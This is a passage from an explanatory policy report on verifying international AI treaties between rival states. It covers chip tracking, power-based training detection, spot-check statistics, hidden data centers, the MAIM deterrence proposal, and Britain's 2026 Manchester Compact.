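The strategist Colin Gray, whom Koch and colleagues quote, held that arms control is possible only between states that don't need it, because the rivalry that makes a treaty necessary also prevents it. The INF Treaty is hard to reconcile with this view. Ryan points out that US-Soviet relations in the 1980s were at least as bad as US-Russian relations in 2017, and that fear of a sudden nuclear strike helped persuade both sides to negotiate. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as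 a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to sign lightly monitored treaties, while those that had expected deception risk agreeing to intensive verification.

States can lose the opportunity to detect violations when a treaty ends or a party suspends inspections. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among several that states have abandoned, and notes that in 2023 Russia suspended the inspections and data exchanges under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

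Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Iraq after the Gulf War give some idea of what happens when unwilling states have to join. Both had lost a war and accepted terms they resented, then evaded them for years. West Germany accepted disarmament much more readily after 1945, but by then the Allies had destroyed the Nazi government and occupied the country.

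## Verifying AI agreements between rival states

A sensor at the exit of a missile plant let inspectors recognize a banned missile and revealed very little else. Researchers want similar checks for AI data centers, but their task is harder because a data center looks much the same whether its owner is training a banned model or using a model to answer customers' questions.

A state that wants a rival's trust has to show that its declared data centers do only permitted work and that it has no large undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues split this into four claims:

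- The declared computing really produced the models and answers that the state lists.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, follow the agreed rules.
- Nobody used the declared chips for anything else.
- There are no hidden data centers, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

A cheating state only has to defeat the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 97 percent of violations in declared data centers but only half of those in hidden ones, a state that wants to cheat would build a hidden one, and the treaty's real detection rate would be 50 percent. A state would also find it hardest to prove that it has no hidden data centers, because showing an inspector its chips doesn't prove that there are none anywhere else.

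### Three designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle test all four claims by itself. The layers cover only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so small users are not affected. In the table, the host is the state under inspection.

| Layer | What it records | Who has to trust what | How it protects secrets | Readiness |
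|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of the models, data and code a chip used | The inspecting state has to trust the host's chips and their manufacturer | Agreed tests run on encrypted data and reveal only the result | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips send one another | Both sides have to trust the tap, so both examine its design | The tap has no internet connection | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
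| Physical sensors | Power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Both sides have to trust the sensors and the computers that analyze the readings | The host limits what leaves those computers | The sensors can be simple, but parts of the analysis are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Confidential reports from staff | Staff have to trust that the program will protect them | Staff may report only on agreed subjects | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
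| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' answers | The inspecting state relies on people being poor liars | Inspectors keep to agreed questions | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Each state trusts its own agencies, and others have to take their word | The host has no say in what the agencies learn | Already in use |

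Inspectors need somewhere to analyze sensitive evidence without taking it back to their own country. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster." The inspecting state supplies and operates the chips, so it knows the tests haven't been rigged. The host state controls the building and checks what information leaves, which might be only a pass or fail result.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. It concludes that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that states could probably do so after five years of serious effort. The states would have to install simple monitoring hardware in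 their data centers and build a shared data center, checked by both sides, to process the evidence confidentially.

States may want a treaty before the technology to verify it is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that most of this technology needs years of work, but that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. The main difficulty then becomes political rather than technical, because Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off makes states reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into their facilities.

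### A cap on training runs, from declaration to spot check

Suppose two rival states agree that nobody in either country will train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. One of them declares a data center with 50,000 H100 chips.

The inspecting state first compares the host's declaration of its chips with chipmakers' sales records. The host could have left out chips that it smuggled in or made in its own factories, whose records it controls. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The host could delay the visit or declare part of the building a military secret. Baker and colleagues propose a remedy that nuclear inspectors use, which is to check a facility's design during construction so that nobody can add hidden rooms.

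Next, the host gives the inspectors a log of every large job. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year. One forbidden run would take 16 percent of that, so inspectors can rule it out only if they account for at least 84 percent of the chips' working time. If the host has ten such data centers and can link them for training, the forbidden run takes only 1.6 percent of the total, and the inspectors have to account for more than 98 percent. A physical sensor that is accurate to within a few percent would be enough to check one site, but would be too imprecise to rule out a run spread across ten.

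The host may also try to evade the cap by splitting a training run in two. It could declare two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations and start the second from the model the first produced. The inspectors therefore need to know each model's training history as well as the size of each run.

A power meter can test the claim that certain chips only serve customers and don't train models. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in simulated power readings from a whole facility. When no one tried to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

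The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding training runs. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. It hid up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, it also took roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. Nobody has yet tested the detection method on a real facility with many chips, and other work with a regular cycle can trigger it. The method also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, so it helps most where the host has declared no training at all.

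The last step is the spot check. Inspectors pick random pieces of the log, run them again in the trusted cluster and compare the results. Suppose the host trained a forbidden model and filled 16 percent of its log with invented jobs to cover the time. The chance that 20 random checks include at least one invented job is

1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97 percent

If the host spread the same run over ten data centers, only 1.6 percent of the combined log would be false, and 20 checks would have a 28 percent chance of finding an invented job. Both figures assume that rerunning an invented job exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might construct fake results that pass, and they list the tests needed to catch such results as an unsolved problem.

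At this stage the host could refuse to hand over the data, perhaps because the job really did involve intelligence work. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. That would close a loophole, but a state may refuse because it has other things to hide, as Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s showed.

Scher and Thiergart describe another way to enforce the cap, which doesn't require access to anyone's code. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to one another, but the group would have only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Newer training methods make this approach less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that large-scale training is possible with a hundredth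 of the usual bandwidth.

### When layers fail together

Several imperfect layers can make a strong system if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses a violation 30 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But if there is also a 10 percent chance of an event that defeats all of them at once, the figure becomes

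0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 12.4 percent

A fourth layer that was vulnerable to the same event would only reduce this to 10.7 percent.

A single event could weaken several layers of verification at once. If a host country expels the inspectors, the interviews end and the inspectors lose access to the taps and sensors on the same day. Chips and monitoring devices from one supplier could share a hidden flaw. A security service that frightens employees makes them less likely to report a violation and more likely to lie in interviews. National intelligence is the most independent layer because it doesn't need the host's permission, but its evidence is the hardest for other countries to check.

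Layers of verification can also strengthen one another. A state that wants to defeat the chips' security features needs people to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, and any of them could report the violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 95 percent, compared with 26 percent if only 30 people know.

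Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people these projects need. A state that can train a model with a few dozen loyal staff and thousands of AI agents has far fewer potential whistleblowers. AI may also help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust could examine secret material and report only its conclusion, though the rivals would first have to agree on which system to use.

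### How well inspectors could find hidden chips

The best place to start verification is the chip supply chain, because few companies make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give domestic authorities complete sales records and let international inspectors check samples. The paper argues that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels.

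In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use public data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many chips could be traced this way. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If these chips performed as well as H100s and one state controlled them all, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, thirty times the cap in the example. Most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but sales records alone can't establish that.

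Satellites are good at finding large data centers. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test of satellite detection, software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively hid its data centers, nobody could fully rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

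A state could also cheat by splitting training across many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training over ordinary internet connections between sites with no more than 16 H100s each, the size below which MIRI's draft would not require registration. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $31 million. A run of 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a conventional run of 2 × 10²⁵.

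Even small sites use a lot of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. A site with its own meter would stand out, so a violator would do better to hide it inside a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that use enough power to conceal such a site, and estimates how many random inspections would be needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years.

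| Size of the secret training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | About 270 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because a cheat needs more sites and inspectors only have to find one. When Parshall allows for less favorable hiding places, the middle figure rises to about 6,700. American workplace safety inspectors make around 30,000 visits a year, so even that many visits would be feasible. There is also a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers once stole electricity at some 4,000 sites of roughly this size, and the local utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing readings across its network.

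Parshall uses a modified version of the same simulator as Rahman but arrives at far fewer sites, partly because Parshall assumes connections ten times as fast. If Rahman is closer to the truth, the cheat needs many more sites and is easier to catch. A bigger problem for a treaty is that Parshall assumes honest meter readings and inspectors who never miss the chips. Those assumptions are reasonable for a government policing companies on its own territory, but a government that is itself hiding the chips also controls the utility, and it could generate power off the grid, which the study leaves out.

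Better algorithms help a cheating state in all these estimates. If a dangerous ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁵, the number of inspections in the table rises about ninefold. If the compute requirement halves every year, as in the earlier example, this tenfold drop would take a little over three years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before monitoring of declared chips does. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a particular ability forever. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced models, so that societies have time to prepare before weaker actors catch up.

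### After a violation

An accusation may be wrong even when the detection system is good. Suppose one state in ten has a secret project, and inspectors detect 90 percent of such projects but also wrongly accuse 5 percent of honest states. A third of their accusations would then be false. That error rate is tolerable if an accusation leads to a request for an explanation, but not if it leads to an air strike. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest starting with questions and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

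It may be unclear whether a government or one of its companies was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that governments be expected to detect and report violations on their own territory, so that failing to report one would be evidence of complicity.

The penalties for a confirmed violation include sanctions and the loss of shared benefits, such as access to the other side's AI. The injured state could also abandon its own limits, but, as Iklé pointed out, that leaves the cheat no worse off than without a treaty. Cutting off the violator's supply of new chips would be a stronger penalty. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, a state that holds 20 percent of it and receives no more will hold 10 percent after one year and 5 percent after two. But the chips it already has would keep working, and they may be enough to finish the forbidden run. The threat would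 also work better against China than against the United States, which controls most of the supply chain together with its partners. A treaty between the two would need some other way to punish American violations.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a harsher deterrent called "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred each superpower from attacking first. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. Supporters argue that major powers would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, so it is safer if everyone knows where the limits are.

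The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state following MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence about how close the rival is. Critics also doubt that sabotage would work for long, since a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and spread its training over many sites. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centers could also start a war. The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hide their data centers, which makes verification harder. After the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. MAIM might deter states from racing openly with huge, visible data centers, but it seems a poor substitute for inspections and could easily end them.

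### The case for resilience instead

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that a comprehensive treaty is futile. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, but AI models are software that anyone can copy, and the chips have many innocent uses. States also tend to abandon commitments once the drawbacks become clear, and open societies would comply more visibly than closed ones. Giving up AI development also means giving up better medicine and economic growth, which voters are unlikely to accept for long.

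Koonin would instead require American developers to document their tests and incidents for the government, strengthen defenses against AI-enabled attacks and keep the United States in the lead. Koonin would limit international agreements to a few extreme uses, such as designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. Others are also pessimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's view that AI runs on "just distributed computing," which no one could govern without controlling computing in general. Dasdan rates AI as less favorable than past arms control successes on most of eight dimensions.

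The argument that AI agreements can't be verified is strongest for small models. Koonin's example is a 70-billion-parameter model, which would look from outside like a weather forecast. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the cap in the worked case. Training runs above the cap need thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers, and they leave traces in sales records and power use. Koonin's claim that AI has no detectable signature therefore goes too far, although it may become truer as algorithms improve.

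Some of the narrow agreements that Koonin prefers, such as limits on autonomous weapons, may be harder to verify than a cap on training. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, mainly because armies won't let rivals examine the weapons. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons may also be hard to verify, because a small group could do this with very few chips. Such a ban might still be worth having as a norm, like the Biological Weapons Convention.

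Koonin's other two objections are harder to answer, because better sensors don't make a state want an agreement. Even people at Hoover disagree about what follows. According to Koonin, the historian Niall Ferguson argues in another Hoover paper that the danger of a race justifies rapid arms control between the United States and China. Resilience and verification can also support each other. Stronger defenses mean an attacker needs more computing to do serious harm, which makes violations easier to find, and a treaty gives defenders more time.

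### Diplomacy in late 2026

The most prominent recent proposal is Britain's Manchester Compact. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal in 2027, when Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The compact's main elements would be people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and outside safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain intends to pursue international agreement before passing its own AI law, though it faces pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*,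 2026).

These elements are closer to California's disclosure rules and today's safety audits than to arms control. The G20 works by consensus and can't punish a member, so the compact would depend on governments wanting to keep it. It could still be useful, because inspectors need declarations to check, and governments used to reporting incidents may later find it easier to declare data centers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China on board.

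As with company audits, even a fully verified agreement would be only as effective as its rules. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their bilateral dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Technical work has begun without a treaty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter amodo, describes pilot projects and gives examples of what developers might one day prove, such as that certain chips only run models and don't train them.

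War on the Rocks, a national security publication, draws a lesson from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections. A first AI agreement might similarly cover the largest data centers, which satellites can already see, and leave smaller and more secret ones for later.
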